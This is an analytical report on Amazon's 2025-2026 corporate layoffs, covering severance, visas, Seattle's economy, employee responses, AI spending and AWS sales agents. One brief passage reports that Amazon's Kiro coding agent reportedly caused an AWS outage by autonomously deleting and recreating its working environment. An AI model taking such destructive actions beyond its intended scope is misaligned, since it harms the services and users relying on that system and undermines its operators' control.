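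AWS also told CRN that it had notified the vast majority of its affected employees on January 28. Amazon could not have done this in countries that require long consultations, so most of the AWS cuts were probably in North America and other places where it could act quickly. This may not be true of Amazon's other divisions.

### The 90 days on the payroll

The 90 days began on January 28, so the first departures came on April 28. Amazon said in its Washington notice, quoted by Daily Fly, that the law required "only 60 days' advance notice" and that the company was giving everyone at least 90.

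The extra month was less generous in states that already require 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon lays off thousands amid boosts in AI investments*, which discusses the same offer in the October round, names New York, New Jersey and Maine as such states and suggests that Amazon may have chosen 90 days simply to comply with their laws. That could explain the choice, since one rule for the whole country is easier to administer. But nearly all the corporate jobs in the January notices described above were in Washington and California, where Amazon could have given 60 days.

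In Washington, an employer that gives less than the required 60 days' notice can owe each employee back pay and the value of lost benefits for up to 60 days. It can also owe a penalty of up to $500 a day, which it can avoid by paying the employees promptly. Employees have three years to sue. Amazon therefore chose to add about 30 days of pay and benefits in Washington beyond the 60 days covered by law.

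Departures in Washington were due to continue until late June, so some employees there would stay on the payroll for almost five months. Some in New York would remain into May, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026).

Amazon appears to offer much the same terms whatever the size of the layoff. In a separate round of 84 job cuts in Washington, with departures in February 2026, a spokesperson said employees would receive 90 days of full pay and benefits, transitional health coverage and help finding a new job, according to The American Bazaar.

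### Finding another job at Amazon

As in the store closures, employees who accepted another Amazon job before their last day would not be laid off, so the 2,198 jobs in the Washington notice are a maximum. Amazon filed the notice two days into the search period, so it does not show how many employees found another job at the company.

The search was probably difficult. About 16,000 people worldwide were losing their jobs at roughly the same time, and many had similar skills. Some employees cut in the October round were still on the payroll, with departure dates as late as May 26, and could have been applying for the same openings. Managers also had fewer management jobs to apply for, because Amazon wanted fewer managers.

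The January memo also left out Amazon's October promise to prioritize internal candidates. Even if the company kept that policy, it had fewer recruiters to help those candidates because of the October cuts.

### Severance and health insurance

Amazon said that employees who did not find another job at the company, or chose not to look for one, would receive severance pay, outplacement services and health insurance benefits "as applicable." Outplacement services help people find work at another company, for example through coaching or résumé advice.

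Galetti's memo gives no severance amounts or formula. The nearest public guide is the October round, for which Amazon estimated about $1.8 billion in severance, according to GeekWire's *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (2026). That is about $129,000 for each of the 14,000 jobs, compared with about $35,000 per job in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much better the terms had become. If the $1.8 billion also covered some of the cuts Amazon was already planning for January, the average would be lower. It would be $60,000 if the money covered all 30,000 jobs. The average also depends on the seniority of the people who left and the countries they worked in, so it does not show what a particular engineer in Seattle received.

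### Employees on H-1B visas

The 90 days mattered most to employees on H-1B visas, because their right to stay in the United States depended on their jobs. When an H-1B worker's job ends, they generally have up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, change immigration status, or leave the country.

The 60 days normally begin after the last day of paid employment, not when the employee learns of the layoff. Someone Amazon notified on January 28 and paid until April 28 would usually have had until about June 27, 150 days after the notice. Severance pay does not normally extend the deadline, so an extra month on the payroll could be worth more to these employees than the same amount in severance.

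A new employer also has to file a petition with the government before the 60 days run out, so a worker needs an offer some time before then. Getting one that quickly is hard when other technology companies in the same city are laying off people with the same skills.

Amazon employed more H-1B workers than any other US company, and many of the jobs it cut were in engineering, so the layoffs very likely affected a large number of these workers. The Washington notice does not give the number, because the state does not ask employers to report visa status.

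### The effect on Seattle

Amazon's two rounds cut 4,501 corporate jobs in Washington, about 9% of the roughly 50,000 the company had in the Seattle region. Halverson reported that technology companies had laid off almost 9,800 people in the state between January 2025 and early February 2026. Amazon accounted for nearly half of that total and Microsoft for more than 3,200. In the week that the state released Amazon's notice, the phone company T-Mobile said it was laying off 393 people in Washington.

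The research firm Revelio Labs found that more than 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026, more than in any other state except California (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*).

The local economy was already weak. The Seattle area lost 12,900 jobs across all industries in 2025, its first annual decline since 2009, according to Puget Sound Regional Council figures cited by GeekWire. Amazon's cuts probably contributed little to that number directly, because even the employees it notified in October stayed on the payroll until at least January 26. Most of the income losses from both rounds would have affected the local economy between then and late June 2026. If none of the 4,501 people found other work in the area, their lost jobs would equal about a third of the 2025 decline.

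The layoffs also put the city government's revenue at risk. About 75% of Seattle's payroll-tax revenue comes from ten companies, nine of them in technology, according to a city forecast that Axios described. Downtown shops and restaurants depend on office workers. Many small businesses near Amazon's buildings had welcomed its order to return to the office five days a week, and the layoffs took away some of those customers. They also threatened to make offices harder to fill when the city's vacancy rates were already at record highs.

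In October, after the first round of cuts, Markham McIntyre, director of Seattle's Office of Economic Development, told Axios that the regional workforce council was holding workshops to connect laid-off employees with jobs. He wanted to keep "talented people here," which would be hard if the main local employers in their field were all cutting staff.

Mark Harmsworth of the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, told The Center Square that AI and normal downsizing had caused the technology layoffs, but that companies were also looking to move employees to other states. He warned of larger cuts if Washington went ahead with new taxes on wealth and income. The layoffs are little evidence that Amazon was leaving, because Washington lost about 9% of its Amazon corporate jobs over the two rounds, almost the same as the 8.6% the company cut worldwide. Amazon could still shift its workforce gradually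 by hiring more people in other states, which would not appear in a layoff notice.

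## How employees responded, and the AI tool used to guess which teams were hit

Employees who kept their jobs in October 2025 spent the next three months expecting another round of cuts. During that time, more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter criticizing Amazon's AI plans. When the second round came and Amazon did not say which teams it affected, one employee used an AI tool to compile a list from colleagues' messages. Most employees who spoke to reporters did so anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their prospects elsewhere.

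### The three months between the rounds

The October cuts surprised many employees. Halverson reported in *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs, leaving workers feeling 'expendable'* that they had expected Amazon's growing revenue to keep their jobs safe. McClain, a former employee, told Nickelsburg that Amazon had informed him there was "no longer a need to show up for work." GeekWire described a long Reddit thread where others posted their job level, location, organization and years of service.

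By January, employees were expecting more layoffs. A security engineer at AWS told Halverson that everyone had "ramped up their effort" after October and that he had gone from working 40 hours a week to 80. At 3 a.m. on January 28, hours after Amazon had sent some AWS staff the layoff message too early, his phone prompted him to reenter his work password. The password failed, and he learned from his email that he had lost his job. He still spoke warmly of the work and his colleagues.

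The extra hours may have made no difference. Amazon did not describe either round as a response to poor performance, and Bloomberg's sources said some managers had chosen in October to make their cuts in the new year. It is unclear whether those managers had already decided whom to cut.

The engineer's account also suggests a problem with measuring how much AI helped. If many people worked longer hours because they were afraid, their teams would have produced more that winter with or without better tools. But 80 hours is one person's estimate, and there is no public record of how common such hours were.

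After the January cuts, laid-off employees told The Seattle Times that their severance depended on how long they had worked at Amazon. One software engineer called the job market "dire." The Next Web's *Amazon has cut 57,000 jobs* reported that job searches that once took four months could now take 12 to 18, and that remaining employees had heavier workloads.

### The open letter about Amazon's use of AI

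Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, an advocacy group inside the company, organized the open letter to Jassy and his senior leadership team. It began gathering signatures in October and published the letter in late November, according to HR Grapevine's *'Staggering damage'* (2025). The letter listed signers only by job title and, in many cases, their part of the company. They included senior engineers and product managers as well as warehouse workers and delivery drivers.

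The letter accused Amazon of abandoning its climate goals to build AI, and of pushing employees to use AI while preparing to employ fewer of them. Signers wrote that Jassy's promise of more exciting jobs did not match their experience of higher output targets, shorter deadlines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes. They made three demands:

- **Energy:** Amazon should run all its data centers on new, local renewable power around the clock, stop building custom AI for oil and gas drilling, and publish a detailed plan for meeting its climate commitments.
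- **Employee voices:** Working groups of non-managers should have significant control over whether and how their organizations use AI, and over any layoffs or hiring freezes related to it.
- **Surveillance and violence:** Amazon should not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

The demand for employee working groups bears most directly on the job cuts. The groups would have given ordinary staff a say in AI-related layoffs, but Amazon would still have decided which layoffs counted as AI-related. It could have called the October cuts cultural, as Jassy did, and denied the groups a say in them.

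Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told Paoli that the claim about abandoned climate goals was "categorically false," citing two nuclear energy agreements and more than 600 renewable energy projects. The letter had cited a roughly 35% rise in Amazon's emissions since 2019. Both sets of facts can be true, since a company can invest in clean energy while its total emissions grow. Asked about AI-related job cuts, Glasser referred Paoli to Galetti's October memo, which does not address employee working groups.

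Around December 1, the letter had signatures from 1,039 employees, less than 0.1% of Amazon's workforce, and 2,436 people outside the company. GeekWire reported more than 1,200 employee signatures when Amazon announced the January cuts, and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice listed 1,235 by April. The January cuts therefore did not produce a surge of new signatures, although the group said they had damaged morale. Employees may have been afraid to sign, or may have objected to the layoffs without sharing the letter's views on climate and surveillance.

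Some members of the group later spoke under their own names. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'Big Tech is desperate'* that software engineers Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand addressed a Seattle city hearing on data centers in June 2026. Schloesser contrasted Amazon's spending on AI with its 30,000 layoffs and called for a tax on large layoffs to fund city jobs. Wigand wanted local governments to set the terms for new data centers. Amazon responded that it respected its employees' right to voice their opinions and had no plans to build data centers in the city. The council approved a one-year moratorium on data centers.

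### The AI-generated list of January 28

Amazon did not name the affected teams when it announced the 16,000 cuts, so employees shared what they knew on the company's Slack. One employee used Pippin, an internal AI tool, to list the teams that seemed from the messages to have lost people, and shared the list with colleagues. The employee warned that it "may not be 100 per cent accurate," according to The Hans India's *Amid Amazon’s 16,000 Layoffs, Employee Uses AI Tool*, which relied on Business Insider's reporting.

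In a job advertisement, Amazon describes Pippin as an "AI-assisted design and planning tool" that employees use to plan, write and collaborate while developing software. It was not designed to track layoffs, but people also use it to draft and summarize documents, which is closer to what the employee did. The advertisement says Pippin was about to take over 384,000 daily users from Quip, another document tool. That is more than the usual estimate of Amazon's entire corporate workforce, so either the estimate is too low or the users include people outside the corporate staff, such as contractors.

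The list covered several parts of AWS, including Bedrock (which provides AI models to customers), Redshift (which stores and analyzes data) and the consulting group ProServe. It also named Prime, delivery, Alexa, retail and human resources teams.

Business Insider reporters separately reviewed internal messages about layoffs in Bedrock, Redshift, ProServe, the Prime subscription business and a team working on the last stage of delivery, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *An Amazon employee used an AI tool to analyze potential teams*. They could not verify the full list, and Amazon did not respond when they asked about it. The messages make cuts in those five groups much more likely, but do not show how many people lost their jobs there.

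The employee said Pippin had helped "parse conversations from today." Amazon had begun notifying people that morning, so the list was mostly a summary of reports about cuts it had already made, though a few of the messages may have been speculation about future cuts. The Hans India overstated this in its headline, which said the employee had used AI to "predict who might be next."

Even as a summary, the list could easily be wrong, because the number of messages about a team isn't a reliable measure of how many people it lost. A division of 2,000 that lost 20 people might generate far more discussion than a team of 30 that lost 15. The people who knew most about the cuts may also have been unable to post. The AWS security engineer's password had stopped working by the time he learned of his layoff, and if Amazon cut a whole team at once, there might have been no one left on the team to write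 about it on Slack.

Rumors could cause the opposite error, because one employee's false claim that a team had lost jobs could look like several independent reports if others repeated it in five channels. An AI summary might also turn a question, such as whether Alexa was affected, into a statement that it was. Pippin could not have included discussions in private channels unless the employee using it had access to them. Teams in countries where Amazon still had to consult employee representatives might not have appeared either.

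Some entries on the list would probably have been right even if the employee had guessed. If Amazon had cut 4.6% of its corporate jobs at random, a group of 100 people would have had a 99% chance of losing at least one person, compared with 38% for a team of ten. Layoffs are not random, but a division as large as retail was very likely to lose someone. Reuters had also named AWS, retail and human resources six days earlier. Entries for specific teams, such as Redshift, were therefore more useful.

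The job titles in Amazon's Washington layoff notice do not show which entries were correct, because software engineers with the same title could work on Redshift or Prime. The Reddit thread from October was probably a better source, because people were reporting their own layoffs, though it was also incomplete and hard to verify.

### Whether AI tools sped up employees' work

Several employees told the Guardian in 2026 that Amazon's AI tools often created extra work. People Matters' *Amazon employees spend more time fixing AI-generated work* summarizes the newspaper's interviews with more than half a dozen people. Dina, a software developer in New York, said her job had shifted from writing code to fixing the output of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. She called this "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused," and said she and many colleagues did not think the tool made them much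 faster.

Lisa, a supply chain engineer, estimated that the tools worked properly about one time in three and said that checking the output often took longer than doing the task herself. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, while using an AI tool and checking its output takes 20. If the output is unusable, the employee must then do the task by hand. With one success in three, the average is 60 minutes, so the tool saves no time, but with two in three the average falls to 40. Teams with different kinds of work could therefore disagree about whether the same tool saves time.

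How much time AI saves also depends on which part of the work Amazon measures. Denny, a software engineer in the retail division, described a colleague who said an AI agent had saved nearly a week on a new feature. Other engineers then left dozens of comments about errors in the code, and Denny said the project took at least as long as it would have without the agent.

Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan objected that the Guardian had drawn "broad conclusions from a small number of interviews," according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload*. MacLachlan said that employees were spending less time on rote work and that the vast majority of teams reported significant value from their tools. A few interviews cannot represent hundreds of thousands of employees, but MacLachlan's quoted statements include no figures to support Amazon's claim. The interviews describe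 the tools available at the time, which may have improved since.

One of Amazon's favorable examples came from its human resources leader, who used AI to write 100,000 lines of code 25 years after she last programmed. Slashdot's *Amazon's HR Lead Uses AI Tool to Write 100,000 Lines of Code* reports that more than 1,500 people on her team joined an event to build their own software. Her account and the engineers' can both be true, because AI can let someone build an app they could not have written before while professional programmers still spend hours checking its changes to a large existing system.

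The Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an AWS outage in December by autonomously deleting and recreating the software environment it was working in. Amazon blamed "user error." In a statement quoted by TechTarget, it said that someone had set the access permissions incorrectly and that the outage affected one service in one region. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents." Amazon removed the reference before a meeting about the outages.

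Amazon was also tracking how much its employees used AI. According to an internal retail division document described in People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*, adoption among the division's engineering teams was about 60% in February, with a goal of 80%. Most teams were expected to triple how often they released software. Engineers complained about mandates, unclear measures of success and too many overlapping tools. Amazon said it did not centrally require any particular tool, though it could still have expected teams to use some form of AI.

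Employees told NPR that managers tracked their AI use on a dashboard, and said they expected it to count in their performance reviews (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Amazon denied instructing managers to include AI use in reviews. By May, some employees were running unnecessary tasks through an internal AI agent tool to raise their usage figures, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). High usage is therefore poor evidence that the tools saved time.

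Some employees also worried that they were helping to build their replacements. A software engineer told Halverson that staff were "training AI models every day" and that Amazon treated them as expendable. Correcting an AI tool's work does not necessarily train the underlying model, and her account does not show that Amazon was using employees' corrections for training.

Using AI heavily did not protect every Amazon employee from the layoffs. N. Lee Plumb, who led his team's efforts to adopt AI, lost his job in January after eight years at the company. He said that only five people at Amazon used Kiro, one of its AI tools, more than he did, and that managers received reports on employees who were not using such tools (Carrier Management, 2026). Plumb was also running for Congress on a platform opposing the technology industry's use of work visas, so he had a political interest in criticizing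 the layoffs. Amazon may have eliminated his position for reasons unrelated to how well he used AI.

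## Amazon's AI spending set against what the cuts saved

On February 5, 2026, eight days after announcing the 16,000 job cuts, Amazon said it expected about $200 billion of capital expenditure that year, most of it for AI and AWS. The timing encouraged a common explanation for the layoffs, that Amazon was cutting payroll to pay for data centers. The 30,000 cuts probably save the company $6 billion to $9 billion a year, only about 3% to 4% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The savings make a bigger difference to reported profit, because Amazon spreads the cost of equipment over several years.

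### How the spending plans grew

Amazon (2026) reported in its fourth-quarter results that it bought $131.8 billion of property and equipment in 2025. After subtracting incentives and the proceeds of equipment sales, the total was $128.3 billion, 65% more than in 2024. Amazon uses this net figure when it discusses capital expenditure with investors.

Its forecasts changed as follows:

| Date | Forecast |
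|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | About $125 billion for 2025, and more in 2026 |
| February 5, 2026 | About $200 billion for 2026 |
| April 29, 2026 | "Largely the same" |
| July 30, 2026 | About $220 billion for 2026 |
| October 29, 2026 | Still about $220 billion for 2026, and significantly more in 2027 |

The first forecast comes from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so investors knew two days after the first 14,000 cuts that spending would rise again, though not by how much. In StatementDog's transcript of the July 2026 earnings call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Jassy attributed that month's $20 billion increase to the price of memory chips, which means Amazon was mostly paying more for equipment it already planned to buy.

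Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), which also reported the forecast for 2027. Spending for the first nine months totaled about $172 billion. To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to cut spending to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, so the final figure could well be higher.

The total covers robots and satellites as well as AI (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

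### Growth, profit and borrowing

Amazon's cloud business and profits grew quickly while it was cutting jobs, but its free cash flow fell sharply. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | AWS sales growth | Operating income | Free cash flow, previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $34.2 billion | 20% | $17.4 billion | $14.8 billion |
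| Q4 2025 | $38.5 billion | 24% | $25.0 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $43.2 billion | 28% | $23.9 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $53.1 billion | 37% | $27.5 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $75.9 billion | 39% | $28.1 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Operating income for the first nine months of 2026 was $79.4 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter release that operating cash flow had also grown, rising 29% over the previous 12 months to $168.3 billion. The cash shortage came from capital expenditure, which was about $211 billion over the same period.

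Amazon's long-term debt nearly doubled in six months, from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $128.9 billion at the end of June, according to its second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). It still had $123 billion in cash and securities. In the same six months, it spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in other companies and similar investments, which do not count as capital expenditure.

Amazon's free cash flow was still positive when it announced the two rounds of layoffs, so it was not cutting jobs to cover an existing shortfall. But free cash flow had fallen from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, and Amazon was planning to spend much more, so it could have cut jobs in anticipation of a future shortfall.

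### What the money buys

Most of the spending goes to data centers and the equipment inside them. Jassy told investors in July that Amazon starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install servers and earn money from it. The building then lasts more than 30 years. Amazon buys servers and networking equipment only a few months before using them, and they last at least five to six years. He said this equipment earns back its cost in a little under three years on average.

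The servers mainly use two kinds of AI chip: Trainium, which Amazon designs itself, and chips it buys from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. In April, Jassy said that Trainium made up the largest number of the AI chips Amazon was bringing in, but that Amazon was still ordering "substantial quantities" from Nvidia, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He did not say how much Amazon was spending on each.

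Anthropic trains its Claude models on more than 500,000 second-generation Trainium chips in a computing cluster called Project Rainier. Jassy told investors that by October, Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, it would install around 2.25 million in a year.

Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon "tens of billions of dollars" of capital expenditure each year compared with using other companies' chips. Even $20 billion would be more than twice this report's highest estimate of the savings from the job cuts.

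Amazon expects to double its data centers' power capacity from the 2025 level by the end of 2027, according to StatementDog. It has signed contracts to secure electricity for current and future operations. Electricity is a running cost, while the equipment that delivers it to the servers is part of capital expenditure.

Amazon uses some of its computing capacity to develop its own AI models, including a family called Nova. Jassy said in July that AWS could succeed without a leading model of its own, but having one would give Amazon more control over its costs, priorities and speed. Amazon has not disclosed how much of the $220 billion is for this work.

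Most of the capacity is for customers. In October, AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in business that customers had agreed to but Amazon had not yet delivered. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion on AWS from May 2026 to April 2036, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it has helped finance one of its largest customers.

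### Severance charges

Amazon recorded severance charges of $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $730 million in the fourth, about $2.5 billion in total. In its third-quarter release, Amazon described the first as mainly for "planned role eliminations." Chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky mentioned no further charge in his prepared remarks on the first quarter of 2026, and the second-quarter release lists none.

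Amazon recorded nothing for the January layoffs in the quarter when it announced them. Under US accounting rules, a company with an established severance plan generally records the cost once layoffs are probable and it can estimate the amount, which can happen before it tells employees. The $730 million charge probably relates largely to the January round.

The charges suggest that Amazon had already counted some of the January cuts in October. If each charge covered one round, severance would have cost about $129,000 per job in October and $46,000 in January, a difference that is hard to explain when both rounds included many engineers and managers. The average across all 30,000 jobs is about $84,000. At that rate, October's 14,000 cuts would have cost $1.2 billion, leaving about $600 million of the first charge for January's cuts.

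This supports Bloomberg's account that some managers had chosen in October to make their cuts in the new year. It is not conclusive, because the first group may have been more senior or served longer, and the second charge may include severance for store workers. The fourth-quarter results also included $610 million in write-downs, mainly on physical stores.

### What the cuts save each year

Amazon has not published the savings from the layoffs, but a rough estimate is possible:

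- **Number of jobs:** 30,000, the total for both rounds.
- **Assumed cost per job:** $200,000 to $300,000 a year, including salary, stock and benefits.
- **Annual saving:** $6 billion to $9 billion.

The assumed cost per job is close to the $200,000 to $350,000 that Morgan Stanley used for Amazon managers in 2024. It may be too high for junior employees and those in lower-cost countries such as Costa Rica, and too low for senior engineers. The estimate also assumes that everyone whose job was cut left Amazon and was not replaced. The saving would be the same if some of them took other Amazon jobs that would otherwise have gone to outside hires, but smaller if Amazon created new jobs for them.

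Amazon was also hiring. In the second quarter of 2026, it announced a $1 billion investment in a team of AI engineers who would work directly with AWS customers, so some of the savings from the job cuts may have gone to other employees.

On these assumptions, the savings would repay the $2.5 billion in severance charges within about three to five months of the employees' departure. They are much smaller when compared with capital expenditure:

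| Compared with | Amount | Saving of $6 billion | Saving of $9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 capital expenditure | $128.3 billion | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| 2026 forecast, February | $200 billion | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 2026 forecast, October | $220 billion | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Planned increase from 2025 to 2026 | $91.7 billion | 6.5% | 9.8% |

A year's savings would pay for 10 to 15 days of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Even dismissing all 350,000 corporate employees would have saved Amazon only $70 billion to $105 billion a year, less than half of the $220 billion, so payroll cuts could never have been the main way to pay for the data centers. The savings from the actual cuts recur, however, and would total $30 billion to $45 billion over five years if Amazon did not hire replacements.

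The published accounts show only faint signs of the savings. General and administrative expenses, which include the cost of many corporate support jobs, fell 4% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Stock-based pay fell from $10.2 billion to $10.1 billion, while sales grew 18%. Technology and infrastructure expenses rose by $12.6 billion, but that category combines engineers' pay with the cost of running data centers, so it could have risen even if payroll savings were large.

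### Why accounting treats wages and equipment differently

Most wages reduce a company's profit in the year employees do the work. A company uses a server or data center for years, so accounting rules require it to spread the cost over that period. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

Suppose Amazon has $6 billion to spend, and compare three uses of the money:

| Use of $6 billion | Cash spent in the first year | Reduction in first-year profit |
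|---|---|---|
| Wages | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Servers that last six years | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Buildings that last 30 years | $6 billion | $0.2 billion |

Moving $6 billion from wages to servers would therefore raise first-year operating profit by $5 billion, before counting any sales the servers bring in. Free cash flow would not change, because Amazon would spend the same amount either way.

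The benefit to profit would be temporary if Amazon made the same switch every year. Depreciation would be $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $6 billion by the sixth, when it would equal the wages saved. Only the money earned from the servers could then leave Amazon better off.

Amazon's depreciation and similar charges, including the cost of video content, totaled $38.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up $9.4 billion from a year earlier. Six months of payroll savings at the estimated rate, $3 billion to $4.5 billion, would offset a third to nearly half of that increase. The actual offset was smaller because many of the employees cut in January were still on the payroll in April or later.

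By the third quarter, almost everyone cut in the two rounds had left. This saved Amazon an estimated $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion that quarter, or roughly one percentage point of its operating margin (the share of sales it keeps as operating profit). Amazon reported a record operating margin of 13.9% that quarter, even as its 12-month free cash flow fell to −$42.4 billion. Both were possible mainly because depreciation spreads the cost of capital spending over several years, while free cash flow counts it immediately.

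### Whether Amazon cut jobs to pay for data centers

Analysts disagree about whether the layoffs and the spending are connected. Gownder of Forrester thought the layoffs freed money for AI infrastructure. Bickley of Info-Tech, like Jassy, blamed earlier overhiring, which would make the layoffs a separate decision from the spending.

The cash figures suggest that the job cuts and the AI spending were mostly separate. In July, Amazon raised its spending forecast by $20 billion, more than twice the highest estimate of the annual payroll savings, without announcing another layoff on the scale of January's. It had plenty of cash and could borrow more. Jassy said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that Amazon would not buy servers without demand for them. If he is right, Amazon would probably have built much the same data centers without the layoffs.

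Gownder's argument is stronger if Amazon was trying to protect its profit and its ability to borrow. Interest expense was $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about $5.3 billion a year at that rate, and the payroll savings would more than cover it. Amazon also had reason to show investors that it was controlling other costs. Herrera reported that investors were worried about its AI spending in October, when the shares initially fell 5% after the results despite the record margin.

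Galetti's October 2025 memo also supports a connection, since she wrote that the cuts would help shift resources to Amazon's "biggest bets." That could describe a general budget decision to spend less on some teams and more on AI, without using the savings from particular jobs to buy particular servers. Amazon has not published the internal budgets that would show whether the capital plan influenced its layoff targets.

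## The AWS agents built for sales and specialist work, March 2026

On March 24, 2026, eight weeks after Amazon announced the 16,000 job cuts, The Information reported that AWS was building AI agents to automate work in sales, business development and other groups that had recently lost staff. One agent would help answer technical questions that thousands of AWS specialists had been handling. Some of those specialists had lost their jobs in January, so the report linked AI to specific jobs more directly than any of Amazon's announcements had. AWS confirmed it was building the agent but denied trying to replace people.

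### What The Information reported

The Information's *AWS Accelerates Internal AI Agents Following Staff Cuts* described an agent for salespeople. When a customer asks a difficult question about cybersecurity or server networking, for example, a salesperson may need a specialist's help. The agent would give the salesperson an answer more quickly.

Summaries of the story differ on how much of the specialists' work the agent would do. McNamee wrote in *Amazon Web Services building internal AI agents to automate functions* that it would handle some of their workload, while TradingPedia (2026) described it as performing the work they used to do. McNamee's version is more plausible, because AWS still employed specialists and said the tool would let them focus on "the most complex, high-value customer challenges."

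It is also unclear how many specialists Amazon had cut. McNamee cited one source who said the January layoffs included some, while TradingPedia cited a former employee who said many of the roles had been eliminated. CRN reported that Amazon's layoff notice in Washington included solutions architects and partner sales managers, but the notice did not show which of them worked for AWS.

### The agent for deals with partner firms

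AWS sells many of its services with the help of partners, such as consultancies and software companies. A partner can register a possible sale with AWS and ask an AWS sales team to help win it, which AWS calls co-selling.

EMARKETER's *AWS develops AI agents to automate sales workflows after mass layoffs* reports that AWS had introduced a second agent the week before The Information's story. The agent would help AWS salespeople coordinate with partners, update customer records after meetings and assess sales leads. The date and description match the AWS Partner Central agents, which AWS launched on March 16, according to Channel Insider's *AWS Brings AI Sales Agents to Partner Central* (2026).

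Matt Yanchyshyn of AWS told Channel Insider that partners had submitted millions of possible deals in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. Most lacked critical information, so AWS teams spent hours following up by hand. With the new agents, a partner can upload meeting notes and have the deal record filled in automatically. The agents can also check whether a deal qualifies for AWS funding and draft the request, which the partner reviews before submitting it. People who tested the agents told AWS that they reduced back-and-forth with its partner development managers.

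The partner agents are a clearer case of automation than the specialist agent, because AWS had released them and identified the work they would save its own employees from doing. But that work was growing quickly, and if the number of deals doubles while software halves the time each one takes, AWS still needs the same number of people.

### How Field Advisor answers a question

AWS has not published a description of the specialist agent. It has described a similar assistant for its sales staff, called Field Advisor, but has not said whether the agent The Information reported on is Field Advisor, part of it or a separate system.

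AWS launched Field Advisor in April 2024. The first version used internal sales materials and public AWS documentation to answer questions, and could analyze files employees uploaded. AWS later had more than 20 specialized sales agents, and employees struggled to know which one to use, so AWS rebuilt Field Advisor to choose among them, as its *Powering agentic AI sales strategy with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. The new version runs on Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for operating agents, and uses a Claude model from Anthropic.

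Suppose a customer asks whether an AWS database meets the rules for storing patient records. Field Advisor would handle the question roughly as follows:

1. The salesperson types the question in Slack or in the customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where sales staff record customers and deals. Field Advisor verifies the salesperson's identity, which determines what information it can use.
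2. A supervisor agent analyzes the question. It can search for the answer itself or pass the question to a specialized agent, such as one for compliance.
3. The search finds relevant passages in AWS's internal documents.
4. The AI model writes an answer based on those passages, and Field Advisor attaches references to them.
5. If the salesperson asks to add a follow-up task to the CRM system, Field Advisor shows the proposed entry and waits. It changes the database only after the salesperson approves.

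Developers call this combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use information that was not in its training data, such as a new price list, without further training.

The approval step protects the customer database but does not ensure that the technical answer is right. AWS's account does not mention requiring a specialist to check answers before they reach a customer. The salesperson can read the references, but someone who would normally have asked a specialist may not notice that a document is out of date or does not fit the customer's systems. AWS also automatically tests whether answers are relevant and faithful to their sources, but these tests are better at catching invented facts than unsuitable advice.

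An agent like this is therefore most useful for routine questions that AWS has already answered in writing. Unusual problems, where the documents conflict or do not cover the customer's situation, still need someone with experience.

### How much time the tools save

All the published estimates of time saved come from AWS and its employees. One appears in *Lessons from our alliances*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey about AWS's sales organization that uses data through July 2026. Another appears in a quotation in AWS's account of the 2024 version.

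| Task | Reported saving | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and updating CRM records | Up to 2 hours a week | AWS, for some sales representatives |
| Turning meeting notes into CRM tasks | At least 15 minutes for one customer | An AWS solutions architect |
| Summarizing a customer's business goals | 4 to 8 hours per customer | An AWS consultant using the 2024 version |
| Preparing a customer strategy | About 7 hours per engagement | AWS, in McKinsey's article |

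AWS did not explain how it measured these savings, and it has a commercial reason to publicize them because it sells the services it used to build Field Advisor. The consultant's estimate is especially high. For someone who prepares for about five customers a month, it implies a monthly saving of 20 to 40 hours, or up to a quarter of a full-time employee's hours.

AWS's figure of two hours a week is 5% of a 40-hour week. According to McKinsey, the sales organization has nearly 40,000 field staff. If each saved two hours a week, the total would equal the working time of about 2,000 full-time employees. The real saving from this feature was probably much smaller, since two hours was the maximum and applied to one group.

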